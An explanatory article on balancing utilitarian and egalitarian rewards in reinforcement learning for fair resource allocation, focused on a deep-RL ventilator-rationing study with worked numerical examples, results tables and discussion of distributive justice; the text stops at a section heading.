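# Combining utilitarian and egalitarian rewards in reinforcement learning for fair resource allocation

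## What do utilitarian and egalitarian goals ask of a learning system?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. It suits problems where each decision affects which ones are possible next. Allocating scarce resources is often such a problem. For example, a hospital assigns ventilators each day, a health programme decides each week whom its workers should call, and a city divides its budget each year. The designer of a system for these tasks has to express as a number how good an allocation is.

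Utilitarian and egalitarian goals both have a long history in ethics and economics. A utilitarian system aims for the greatest total benefit, while an egalitarian one aims for an equal distribution or the best possible position for whoever has least. The two goals often agree because waste is bad for both, but they conflict when the person who would gain most from a resource is not the person who has least. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2023) includes both goals in the reward of a system that rations ventilators, whereas most earlier work in the field had pursued efficiency alone.

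### A small allocation task

Suppose a clinic can treat one person a day, and two people, Ada and Ben, each need one treatment. Ada's condition is stable, so treatment brings her 6 units of benefit today or tomorrow. Ben is getting worse, so treatment brings him 5 units today but only 1 tomorrow. The *state* is the information the system has when it chooses whom to treat, which here is who is still waiting and how ill they are. The *action* is that choice. The *reward* is the number the system receives after acting, which here is the benefit of that day's treatment. A *policy* is the rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state.

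Researchers model such a task as a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines this process as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, a probability distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ that is at least 0 and less than 1. In reinforcement learning, the system usually does not know the probabilities or rewards beforehand and has to learn from experience.

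Its aim is the largest expected *return*, which is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, a benefit tomorrow counts nine-tenths as much as the same benefit today. Designers typically omit the discount for tasks that end after a fixed number of steps. The *Q-value* of an action in a given state is the expected return of taking that action and following the policy afterwards. At the clinic, treating Ada first has a Q-value of 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 6.9, and treating Ben first has a Q-value of 5 + 0.9 × 6 = 10.4. A system that maximized only today's reward would treat Ada first and lose most of what Ben could have gained.

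Allocation over time is a sequential problem because today's choice alters the condition of tomorrow's patients and often tomorrow's supply. A ventilator assigned on Monday, for example, may still be in use on Thursday. The discount factor also affects distribution, because it gives less weight to benefits to people treated later. If Ben goes first, Ada's 6 units enter the return as 5.4, although she is no worse off for having waited.

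### Rewards with more than one entry

The Q-values above add Ada's benefit to Ben's, so they don't show how much each person received. A *vector reward* has a separate entry for each person. Without discounting, treating Ada first yields (6, 1) over the two days, and treating Ben first yields (6, 5). A multi-objective Markov decision process differs from an ordinary one only in that its reward is a vector, which makes the return and the value of a policy vectors too.

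Any two numbers have an order, but two vectors may not. In the clinic's case they do, since (6, 5) is better for Ben and no worse for Ada. One outcome *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good in every entry and better in at least one. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no available alternative dominates it, so that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Usually this settles much less than it does for Ada and Ben. Take three policies that would bring two people the following benefits over a whole run, with no chance involved:

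| Allocation | First person | Second person | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20 | 2 |
| Y | 7 | 4 | 11 | 28 | 4 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |

X has the largest sum, Y the largest product and Z the largest minimum. All three are Pareto-optimal, because moving from any one to another leaves one of the two people with less, so efficiency alone cannot decide between them. It would rule out an allocation of (6, 3), which Y dominates, but it would accept both (12, 0) and (5, 5). In *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, Weng (2019) noted that Pareto optimality encodes no notion of fairness. Larger problems can also have exponentially more Pareto-optimal solutions, Weng added, while an autonomous system can carry out only one.

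A learning system needs a function that turns the vector into a single number. The technical literature calls this a scalarisation function or a utility function, but *welfare function* is a better name when the entries are people's benefits. The simplest candidate is a weighted sum, which is less egalitarian than it looks because a fixed, unequal weighting favours a particular person, whether or not that person is behind. If the second person's benefit counts 1.75 times, X scores 13.5, Y 14 and Z 13.75, so the compromise Y comes first. If the two people change places, the options become (2, 10), (4, 7) and (5, 5). The same weights then give 19.5, 16.25 and 13.75, and the most unequal allocation scores highest. For this reason, Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, require a fair solution to be impartial, meaning that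 users with identical characteristics should receive similar treatment. In their formula, reordering the entries leaves the score unchanged.

### What the entries stand for

Impartiality makes sense when the entries represent people with equal claims. Often they represent something else, and much of the confusion in this field comes from switching between interpretations. Weng distinguishes entries that represent criteria, such as power consumption or speed, from entries that represent the welfare of individual users. In allocation problems, an entry may also be the average benefit of a group, such as a district or an ethnic group, and these averages can be equal even when benefits differ widely within each group.

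The entries can also be the two goals themselves, for example "lives saved" and "evenness between groups". Maximising the smaller entry would then raise whichever goal had the lower number, which depends on the units, and would not protect any group. Li and colleagues call their ventilator task multi-objective in this sense. Its objectives are total benefit and fairness, and patient groups appear only inside the fairness objective.

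The same mathematics applies whatever the entries of the reward vector represent, so it is easy to confuse one interpretation with another. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested their fairness methods on three simulated tasks. In the first, the entries were the population densities of sea otters and abalone; in the second, the amounts of gold, gems and stones that an agent collects on a grid; and in the third, the sales of seven advertised products. Collecting gold and stones evenly shows that a method can balance a vector, but whether that balance amounts to treating anyone fairly depends on what the entries represent.

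### The sum, the minimum and equal shares

If $u_1, \dots, u_n$ are the benefits to n people, the *utilitarian objective* is to maximise $u_1 + \dots + u_n$. When n is fixed, the mean gives the same ranking. The best-known modern argument for this objective comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who developed it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) and restated it against the philosopher John Rawls in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). Suppose a person must choose between societies, with an equal chance, 1/n, of being each member of the one they choose. Harsanyi argued that a rational chooser who maximises expected utility will choose the society with the highest average. In the running example, an equal chance of being either person is worth 6 under X, 5.5 under Y and 5 under Z.

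*Maximin* is the rule of maximising the smallest of the $u_i$, and it ranks Z first. Computer scientists usually credit it to Rawls, whose difference principle permits social and economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Maximin is a loose match for this principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* explains that Rawls's least advantaged are an income class and not a single unlucky individual, that their position depends on goods such as income, wealth and positions of responsibility, and that the principle governs a society's economic institutions. Rawls left health care and serious disability to other principles. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) also warned that maximin as a standard of equity is very different from the maximin rule for choice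 under uncertainty. The same distinction applies in machine learning, where preparing for the worst run and helping the worst-off person are separate aims.

Harsanyi's main counterexample is an allocation problem. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy. The second has terminal cancer, and the drug would prolong that patient's life by several months. Harsanyi held that under the difference principle the drug should go to the cancer patient, who is less fortunate, while under utilitarianism and common sense it should go to the patient it would restore to health. Given the limits Rawls put on the principle, the case is a stronger objection to maximin as a rule for choosing among patients than to Rawls's own theory. Designers of rationing systems still cannot ignore it, because those systems choose among patients.

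A second weakness of maximin is that it considers only the worst-off, so it ranks (2, 2) equal to (10, 2). *Leximin* fixes this by comparing the worst-off people first, then the second worst-off if they tie, and so on, which ranks (10, 2) higher. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Rawls endorsed this version. But leximin still ranks an allocation that gives everyone 1 above one that gives a single person 0 and everyone else 100, a ranking that Weng calls debatable.

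*Equality of shares* is another egalitarian aim: everyone should receive the same amount, and smaller differences are better. The gap between two people is zero at both (5, 5) and (2, 2), so a system with this as its only goal would choose (2, 2) over X, although the move takes 8 units from the first person and gives the second nothing. Maximin and leximin never rank such a pure loss as an improvement. An "egalitarian" reward can thus target either the differences between people or the share of the worst-off person, and a system will behave differently under each.

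The rules also differ in what designers must be able to measure. Using the sum requires comparable gains, meaning that one more unit represents the same benefit for everyone. Using maximin requires comparable levels, so that designers can tell who is worse off. Suppose a designer decides that the second person's benefit scale starts 3 units too low and corrects it. The allocations become X = (10, 5), Y = (7, 7) and Z = (5, 8). X still has the highest sum, with 15 against 14 for Y and 13 for Z. But the minima are now 5, 7 and 5, so the best allocation under maximin changes from Z to Y.

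### Fairness needs a memory

Total benefit is convenient for a learning system because it can be summed in any order, across people and across days. If the designer uses each day's total as that day's reward, the return is the total for the run. Daily minimums, however, do not generally sum to the minimum for the run. If one of two people receives 10 on Monday and the other receives 10 on Tuesday, the smallest benefit on each day is 0, but the smaller of their two totals is 10.

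Siddique and colleagues (2026) work through a decision of this type. Two users have so far received (10, 0), and the one remaining action can add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). The second option is more equal on its own, but the first is more equal once the past is included, because it brings the totals to (10, 10) rather than (15, 5). The paper scores outcomes by giving the lower entry a weight of 0.8 and the higher one 0.2. When only the future counts, (5, 5) scores 5 and (0, 10) scores 2. When the past counts too, (5, 5) scores 7 and (0, 10) scores 10.

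An egalitarian goal for a whole run generally requires the system to keep a record of past benefits in its state. Standard methods compute the value of a state by adding the next step's reward to the value of the state that follows, which requires returns to add up across steps. Roijers and colleagues note that a non-linear scalarisation can break this recursion, and that rewriting the problem to make returns additive again can enlarge the set of states until the problem becomes intractable.

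### Two ways of joining the goals

One way to pursue both goals is to subtract a *fairness penalty*, which grows with some measure of inequality, from total benefit. A trade-off weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. If the measure is the gap between the two people, X scores 12 − 8λ, Y scores 11 − 3λ and Z scores 10. X is best when λ is below 0.2, Y is best between 0.2 and one third, and Z is best above one third. Li and colleagues used this method to allocate ventilators, with a penalty on differences between ethnic groups.

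The other way is to choose a single welfare function that rises when anyone benefits, and rises more when that person has little. The product is one example, and it selects Y with no separate penalty. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) lists welfare functions as one of two main schools of thought on fair allocation among several agents. Some families of these functions have parameters that move them from the sum to the minimum. Designers still have to decide how much equity counts when they choose the function's shape.

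## How can unequal treatment be penalised in the reward?

Designing a fairness penalty means deciding how to measure inequality at each step and how much each unit of it should count against total benefit. The ventilator study illustrates both decisions. In versions from 2023 and 2024, Li and colleagues described their work as the first to treat fair allocation of health care resources as a multi-objective deep reinforcement learning problem, where "deep" means that a neural network estimates the Q-values. In the peer-reviewed version of 2025, they kept the method but no longer listed being first among their contributions.

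During the COVID-19 pandemic, US states drew up protocols for deciding who would get a ventilator if there were too few. Many rank patients by the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score, which measures how badly six organ systems are failing. New York's protocol ignores age and pre-existing illness, while the "multiprinciple" protocols of Maryland and Pennsylvania also favour younger patients and those without other serious conditions. Li and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which most such protocols were significantly less likely to give ventilators to Black patients. They wanted a policy that would save more lives than these protocols and treat ethnic groups more equally.

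### The ventilator task

Physicians decide who needs a ventilator, and when there are not enough, the system decides once a day who receives one. For each bed, the state contains the patient's medical condition and whether the patient is already on a ventilator. The condition comes from 38 features, including vital signs, SOFA components, other illnesses, age, sex, and race or ethnicity. Special codes mark a bed as vacant or its patient as having survived or died.

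The state also contains eight running counts, which record how many Black, White, Asian and Hispanic patients have needed a ventilator so far and how many in each group have received one.

The action is a yes-or-no choice, for each bed, of whether to ventilate the patient. The number of ventilators in use cannot exceed the hospital's capacity, C. A ventilated patient also keeps the ventilator until they no longer need it or leave intensive care, even if someone with a better chance arrives. Li and colleagues treat this no-withdrawal rule as optional because practice varies. Maryland's protocol has no mechanism for withdrawal, while New York's uses the SOFA score to reassess patients.

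A patient who needs a ventilator and does not get one dies. A patient who gets one moves on to the next day of a real hospital record, so the researchers did not have to model the course of the illness. New patients then arrive, about 12 a day on average.

### Three terms and a sign error

The reward for each day has three terms:

$$R = (\text{survivors} - \text{deaths}) - 0.1 \times (\text{ventilators in use}) - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

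The first term gives +1 for each patient who leaves alive after ventilation and −1 for each who dies, with or without a ventilator. This is the utilitarian part. The last is the egalitarian part, and it uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions departs from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is group k's share of all patients who have needed a ventilator so far, and $q_k$ is its share of those who have received one. The divergence is zero when the two sets of shares match and positive otherwise.

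The minus sign in front of λ corrects the published formula. All three versions of the study add the KL term, with λ at or above zero, although the text calls it a penalty. Because the divergence is never negative, a system built from that formula would be rewarded for inequality. The ventilation cost avoids this problem because its coefficient is negative (−0.1), whereas λ is listed as +1000. The results also fit subtracting the term, because allocation became more equal as λ rose.

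The daily penalty for ventilation adds up to 2 over 20 days before discounting, which is the whole difference in reward between a survival and a death. It therefore discourages long treatments, which makes utilitarian sense because a long treatment keeps a ventilator from other patients. But it is not neutral between groups, because Hispanic patients in the data spent 6.5 days on a ventilator on average and Black patients 5.9, compared with 4.9 for Asian and 4.3 for White patients.

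### What the divergence charges for

Suppose there are only two groups. The smaller one makes up 20% of the patients who need ventilators but only 15% of those who receive them. The divergence is

$$0.2 \ln\frac{0.20}{0.15} + 0.8 \ln\frac{0.80}{0.85} \approx 0.0575 - 0.0485 = 0.009$$

This number is tiny even though the inequality is serious. A patient from the smaller group has only 71% of the other patients' chance of getting a ventilator. With λ = 1, the penalty would be 0.009 a day, too small to have much effect on what the system learns. With λ = 1000, it is about 9 a day, which equals the reward for nine survivors. Saving a patient who would otherwise die raises the reward by 2, so a day's penalty cancels the gain from saving four or five lives.

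Because the penalty depends on running totals, the same penalty also applies every day until later allocations correct the imbalance. Li and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95, so the weights of all future days add up to 20. A constant daily penalty of 9 would take about 180 from the return, so the effect of a given λ depends on the discount factor.

A weight of 1000 is less extreme than it sounds, because the imbalances in the study were much smaller than in this example. The reported allocation rates and group sizes imply a divergence of roughly 0.0014 for the system trained without the penalty and 0.0001 for the one trained with it. At λ = 1000, these give penalties of about 1.4 and 0.1 a day, in a hospital where about 12 new patients a day need ventilators.

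Four properties of the divergence affect who benefits from the penalty:

- It charges for departures in either direction. If the smaller group received 25% of the ventilators instead of 15%, the penalty would still be about 7. The aim is therefore equality of shares and not maximin, and the term would also be zero if every group's chances fell in the same proportion.
- It gives small groups less protection. Suppose one group received ventilators at a rate of 72% and everyone else at 82%. With the study's test population and λ = 1000, the daily penalty would be about 1.0 if Black patients were behind but only 0.4 if Asian patients were, because there are fewer of them.
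- It covers only the groups that the designers count. The four groups contain 10,998 of the 11,773 admissions in the data. The other 775 patients have no term in the formula.
- It becomes infinite if a group has had patients in need but none has received a ventilator. This can easily happen on the first day of a run, when a group that makes up 5% of arrivals may have a single patient. A working system needs a safeguard, such as a small constant added to every count, which the published formula lacks.

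*Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a later health care study, met a version of the last problem when it tested KL divergence as a penalty on differences between patients' distributions of returns. Where two distributions did not overlap, the divergence was infinite. The related Jensen–Shannon divergence was finite in these cases but constant, so it gave the learning algorithm no direction in which to improve. The most vulnerable patients did markedly worse under these penalties than under the study's own method.

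### Why the counts belong in the state

The system needs the eight running counts because an egalitarian goal for a whole run depends on what has happened earlier in the run. Without them, the system could not distinguish a hospital where the smaller group has so far received 15% of the ventilators from one where it has received 25%, although giving that group another ventilator would reduce the imbalance in the first hospital and increase it in the second.

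Standard reinforcement learning assumes the *Markov property*, meaning that the state contains everything relevant to future rewards and transitions. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, showed that fairness over time generally violates this assumption, and that adding a memory to the state can restore it. They also proved that a finite memory is enough exactly when the record of how each person or group has fared takes only finitely many values and a machine with finitely many states can track it. Totals that grow without limit do not meet these conditions, but a system can still store them when runs have limited length.

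Alamdari and colleagues simulated a bank with a penalty much like the one in the ventilator study. The bank lends to applicants from two groups, and its reward at each step is minus the difference between the numbers of loans the groups have received so far. It also gets a large negative reward if it ends below a 10% profit margin. Every method they tested reached that margin, but the methods differed in fairness. The best one reused each experience by calculating what the reward would have been if the past loan counts had been different. The same technique should work for ventilators, because the counts affect the penalty but not the course of anyone's illness.

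The effect of one decision on the penalty depends on how many ventilators the hospital has already allocated, as well as on each group's share. In the earlier example, a group has 20% of the need and 15% of the ventilators. If the hospital has allocated 100 ventilators so far, giving one more to this group lowers the daily penalty at λ = 1000 from 9.0 to about 6.1. After 1,000 allocations, the same decision lowers it only to 8.7. A patient's group can therefore outweigh a considerable difference in the chance of survival early in a run, but it counts for much less on any one day later.

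Growing totals can also make learning harder. In *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, Kumar and Yeoh (2025) simulated ten recipients who competed for two items at each step. Two of the ten always stood to gain a lot. A system given full totals learned to allocate fairly in runs of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than a system with no memory. When the totals faded by a fixed percentage at each step, they stayed within a fixed range and learning succeeded at every run length. The ventilator study's test period had about 460 daily decisions, within the range where full totals worked in this quite different task, but a permanent system would eventually exceed that range.

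Kumar and Yeoh also avoid penalising the same imbalance every day. Their reward includes the *change* in a fairness score since the previous step. Without discounting, these changes add up to the final score minus the initial one, so an imbalance lowers the total reward once, and correcting it restores the same amount. Under the ventilator study's formula, a temporary imbalance permanently lowers the total reward by an amount that depends on how long it lasted.

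### Scoring patients and filling the capacity

With N beds there are up to 2^N possible actions, one for each combination of ventilating or not ventilating each patient. An ordinary Q-network needs a separate output for every combination, which is impossible for a unit with a hundred beds. Li and colleagues instead used a transformer, a type of neural network that relates every item in a set to every other. It produces two numbers per patient, the value of ventilating that patient and the value of not doing so. The value of a whole action is the sum of the numbers for the option chosen for each patient. The group counts are part of the input for every patient, so a patient's two numbers can depend on how their group has fared.

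Choosing an action is then simple. Patients already on ventilators keep them. The system ranks the new patients by the difference between their two numbers and gives the remaining ventilators to those at the top. Suppose two are free and three patients arrive:

| Patient | Value if ventilated | Value if not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −0.9 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.3 | −1.4 | 1.7 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.8 | 1.2 |

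A and B get the ventilators. B has the lowest value if ventilated, perhaps because of a poorer chance of survival, but refusing B reduces the value the most. We would expect this if B's group has received less than its share.

Once one patient from a disadvantaged group has received a ventilator, giving one to a second does less to restore the balance. The shortcut does not account for this because it adds up separate scores, so the system may overshoot on a given day and have to correct itself when it sees the new counts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical bound on the error from their simplification. In small simulations, the transformer saved about as many patients as an ordinary Q-network when there were up to 12 beds, and more when there were at least 14. At 20 beds, the ordinary network had more than a billion parameters and no longer fitted in the GPU's memory.

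### Testing on hospital records

The data come from Northwestern Medicine, a health system in the United States, and cover 11,773 intensive care admissions between March 2020 and January 2023. About 12% of the patients had COVID-19. All the patients had received ventilators, so the shortage is simulated. Li and colleagues trained the system on the 5,455 admissions up to mid-July 2021, chose its settings using the 1,047 from the next three months, and tested it on the 5,271 from the following 15 months. Splitting the records by date is stricter than splitting them at random, because the system is tested on a later period with its own outbreaks and seasons.

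The main comparison uses 40 ventilators. The authors call this a shortage of about 50% because demand peaked at 85, but the shortage was less severe on most days, and even a lottery met about 76% of requests. The survival figures are relative to a full supply, so 100% means everyone who survived in the real records also survives in the simulation, and 0% means nobody does. The measure of fairness is the *demographic parity ratio*, which is the lowest group's allocation rate divided by the highest group's. A ratio of 100% means all four groups had the same chance of getting a ventilator.

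Li and colleagues compared their networks with a lottery, a youngest-first rule, the SOFA and multiprinciple protocols, and a published decision tree based on body mass index, age and SOFA score. The last two columns show the percentage of requests that each protocol granted.

| Protocol | Survival (%) | Parity ratio (%) | Black patients (%) | White patients (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 75.2 | 96.9 | 75.7 | 75.7 |
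| Decision tree | 76.2 | 94.4 | 75.1 | 75.6 |
| Youngest first | 77.2 | 86.4 | 81.7 | 72.9 |
| SOFA | 80.9 | 92.4 | 73.6 | 79.1 |
| Multiprinciple | 82.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 | 78.8 |
| Network without penalty | 84.8 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.5 |
| Network with penalty | 85.4 | 95.2 | 80.0 | 82.8 |

Without the penalty, the network saved more lives than any existing protocol but also produced one of the widest gaps between groups. The penalty closed most of this gap, mainly by raising the allocation rate for Black patients by 7.5 percentage points, while the rate for White patients fell by less than 2 points. Even the lottery, which selects patients at random, has a ratio of only 96.9% because chance alone produces some differences, so this is about as high as the ratio could realistically rise. The penalised network came within two points of the lottery's score and saved far more patients.

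The penalty raised survival by 0.65 percentage points before rounding, or roughly 25 people over the test period. This gain implies that the network trained without the penalty fell short of the best policy for that period, since no additional goal could improve on the policy that saves the most people. Imperfect training could explain the shortfall, as could differences between the training and test periods. The gain is therefore not evidence that fairness itself saves lives. When Li and colleagues allowed daily reassessment, so that patients could lose their ventilators to others, survival was 90.4% without the penalty and 90.5% with it, while the parity ratio again improved, from 95.1% to 98.5%. The safer conclusion is that equal access did not detectably reduce survival in these data.

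In the study's first version, Li and colleagues reported survival rates about 2.6 points lower for most protocols, with identical allocation rates. The two networks still differed by 0.65 points.

The reported standard deviations, 0.2 points for survival and 1.7 for the penalised network's parity ratio, understate the uncertainty. They measure variation over ten runs with different random seeds, but not how the results might have differed with other patients. The test period had only 239 Asian patients, and an allocation rate of 80% in a group of that size has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns that a noisy finding of parity is not evidence of equal effect. The parity ratio also measures access to ventilators, not survival, and the study's tables do not break down survival by group for each protocol.

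Li and colleagues then removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed. Without the reward for survival, the parity ratio stayed at 95.3% but survival fell to 76.0%, barely better than the lottery. The penalty alone therefore does little to improve survival. Without the ventilation cost, survival was 84.6% and the ratio 94.5%. A simpler network that scored each patient in isolation, and so could not use a group penalty, reached 83.4% survival and a ratio of 88.9%.

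A further experiment varied the source of the training data. In an emergency, a hospital might have to train a new system on records of its existing protocol before letting it make any decisions. A network trained on simulated multiprinciple decisions did as well as the main version, with a parity ratio of 95.3%. One trained on lottery decisions saved as many patients but reached only 91.7%. Li and colleagues suggest that a lottery rarely produces unfair allocations, so the network saw too few penalised examples. This is plausible but incomplete, because training on SOFA decisions, which are less equal than a lottery's, gave a similarly low ratio of 92.2%.

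### Choosing λ

To set the weight λ, Li and colleagues trained systems with different values at the 50% shortage and plotted survival against fairness. Raising λ at first improved fairness without reducing survival, but survival began to fall beyond λ = 1000, so they chose that value. At λ = 1,000,000, the system prioritised fairness and gave little weight to saving lives.

The size of the penalty explains this pattern. At λ = 1,000,000, the small imbalance that remained under the chosen policy, a divergence of about 0.0001, would reduce the reward by roughly 100 a day, which is more than any decision about a dozen new patients could add. *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* reports the same behaviour with its own penalty. A moderate weight increased the quality-adjusted life years of median and vulnerable patients, while an excessive weight made the penalty overwhelm the return.

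Choosing the turning point avoids the hardest ethical question, since it accepts only as much fairness as is possible without saving fewer lives. A designer who wanted more fairness would have to decide how many lives a given gain in equality is worth, which cannot be read from the plot. The method also depends on a turning point existing, and there might not be one in a hospital where even small steps towards equal access reduce the number of lives saved.

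Li and colleagues state that they chose their settings on the validation period, but the plot's caption does not specify a period, so the plot may show test results. If it does, they chose λ using the data meant for evaluating it, and the reported combination of high survival and high parity is somewhat optimistic.

The chosen value of λ also cannot be reused unchanged in a hospital of a different size, because the survival term grows with the number of patients, whereas the divergence depends only on shares. In a hospital ten times as large, the same inequality would reduce the reward by the same 9 points a day, but the survival term would be ten times as large, so λ = 1000 would have about a tenth of the influence. Dividing the survival term by the number of patients would remove this dependence on size.

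Zhao argues that the weights in a health care reward embed judgements about severity and trade-offs, and that researchers should make testing sensitivity to those weights a primary analysis. In Zhao's view, if small changes to the reward produce very different policies, the study has exposed a problem with its specification rather than found a best policy. The ventilator study varied λ and removed whole terms, but its appendix shows no comparable test of the ventilation cost or of other measures of inequality.

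### How far the results carry

Everyone in the records received a ventilator, so the assumption that patients die without one is unavoidable with these data. Li and colleagues call it possibly too pessimistic and repeated the comparison with lower probabilities of death. The penalised network stayed ahead, but its lead in survival over the multiprinciple protocol shrank from 2.1 percentage points (90.5% to 88.4%) when every patient denied a ventilator died to 0.2 when one in ten did. These tests apply the same probability of death to all patients. In reality, some would manage without a ventilator much better than others, and a good policy would take this into account.

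Each network also works for only one level of supply. Li and colleagues trained 85 of them, one for every capacity from 1 to 85 ventilators, each in under half an hour. A hospital whose supply changed during a crisis would have to switch networks, and the authors list a single adaptable model as future work. They examined the trade-off between survival and fairness only at the 50% shortage, so the best λ for milder or more severe shortages is unknown.

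The main limitation is that all the patients came from one health system. Another simulation, *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, used a different population with one ventilator for every two patients. Every protocol except the lottery again produced significant racial disparities, but these favoured Black and Hispanic patients over White patients, even under a pure SOFA rule, which had favoured White patients in the Northwestern data. A KL penalty could in principle correct a disparity in either direction, but its effect on survival may differ when the disparity is reversed.

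No hospital has used the system in these experiments to treat patients. Zhao's review treats such retrospective tests as early stages of evaluation, to be followed by trials in real workflows and monitoring after deployment. A trial could reveal effects that the records cannot, such as doctors overriding the system's choices or recording symptoms differently once they know how it ranks patients. People would also have to agree on the reward before a trial began. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), a study of how New York City classifies residents' complaints, identifies the lack of rewards designed with the affected communities as a gap in earlier work on public services. In the ventilator study, the researchers themselves chose the groups, the measure of inequality and λ.

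## What should be equal, and among whom?

In the ventilator study, fairness meant that each ethnic group received ventilators in proportion to its need. This is equal access, one of several aims that people call egalitarian. A designer might instead want equal survival, an equal chance for every patient, extra weight for the worst-off, or a minimum that everyone reaches. A system learns a different policy under each aim, and also when the designer compares individuals or regions instead of ethnic groups.

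### What each aim would choose

Suppose a hospital has 200 ventilators and 400 patients who need one, 200 in group A and 200 in group B. With a ventilator, 75% of patients in group A and 50% of patients in group B survive, and without one, all patients in both groups die.

| Aim | Ventilators (A, B) | Survivors (A, B) | Total survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most lives saved | 200, 0 | 150, 0 | 150 |
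| Sufficiency (at least 15% of each group survive) | 140, 60 | 105, 30 | 135 |
| Priority to the worse-off | 120, 80 | 90, 40 | 130 |
| Equal access | 100, 100 | 75, 50 | 125 |
| Equal outcomes | 80, 120 | 60, 60 | 120 |

*A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) describes several of these aims as patterns of justice, or rules for distributing benefits between groups. *Sufficientarianism* requires every group to reach a minimum level and tolerates any inequality above it. The table uses a minimum of 15% survival in each group, after which the system saves as many lives as it can. A minimum of 25% would give the same division as equal access, and 30% the same division as equal outcomes. No division could meet a minimum above 30%, so a designer who set one would also need a rule for shortfalls.

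*Prioritarianism* seeks the largest total benefit but gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. The prioritarian score in the table is the sum of the square roots of the groups' numbers of survivors, so a group's tenth survivor raises the score more than its hundredth. Maximin is the extreme case, which gives all the weight to the worst-off group. Here it would choose the same division as equal outcomes, because every ventilator group A gains is one group B loses.

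Equal chances differ from equal access. A lottery among all 400 patients would give each a 50% chance, and each group would receive 100 ventilators on average but rarely exactly 100. A system that aimed for equal access would compensate the next day for an uneven draw, but one that aimed only for equal chances would have no reason to. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, made a similar point about people who share things equally only to avoid favouritism. If their honest procedure happens to produce unequal shares, they have no case for correcting the result.

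Philosophers also disagree about what should be equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) lists resources, welfare, opportunities and capabilities (people's real freedom to achieve valuable ends) among the candidates. Equal access concerns a resource, while equal survival is closer to welfare. Relational egalitarians reject this approach because they think equality is mainly about people not dominating or looking down on one another. A reward that counts ventilators or survivors does not measure how people treat one another.

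### Equality between regions

In *Beyond Individual Triage*, Pugh, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) asked how a government should divide 1,000 new ventilators among four imaginary regions. The last four columns show how many each region would receive under different rules. Excess need is the peak number of patients minus the number of ventilators the region already has.

| Region | Population (millions) | Existing ventilators | Peak need | Equal numbers | By population | By excess need per head | By excess need |
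|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, capital | 9.0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 250 | 280 | 160 | 190 |
| B, deprived urban area | 10.5 | 700 | 2,500 | 250 | 330 | 250 | 350 |
| C, rural area | 5.5 | 300 | 2,200 | 250 | 170 | 490 | 360 |
| D, affluent younger city | 7.0 | 500 | 1,000 | 250 | 220 | 100 | 100 |

A lottery between regions would give each region the same number of ventilators on average. Pugh and colleagues reject this because they think egalitarians should care whether *people* in different regions have the same chance of treatment. Dividing the ventilators by population is better in this respect but ignores how many each region already has. They conclude that allocating by excess need per head is the most plausible egalitarian rule.

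However, this rule does not achieve the equality they describe. At the peak, region C would have enough ventilators for 36% of its patients and region D for 60%. The rule also depends on where the boundaries are. If C were split into two identical regions, each would have the same excess need per head as before, and their combined share would rise from 49% to 66%. A system that aimed to raise the lowest chance of treatment would instead send about 636 ventilators to C and 364 to B, so that both could treat 43% of their patients. It would send none to A or D, which can already treat half of theirs. A vector reward with one entry per region also depends on the boundaries, because treating the entries impartially gives a small region as much weight as a large one.

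Equal access can also conflict with saving the most lives. If 50% of intensive care patients survive in one region and 40% in another, 100 ventilators will save 50 lives per round of patients in the first and 40 in the second. But a lower survival rate may result from poverty, or from a policy of admitting sicker patients, and Pugh and colleagues think it could be doubly unjust to withhold ventilators from people who are already disadvantaged. They still give some precedence to saving the most lives, and think a government should first work out which division of ventilators would do this, then choose a different one only if it knows how many fewer lives that would save.

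### Lotteries and extra weight for disadvantage

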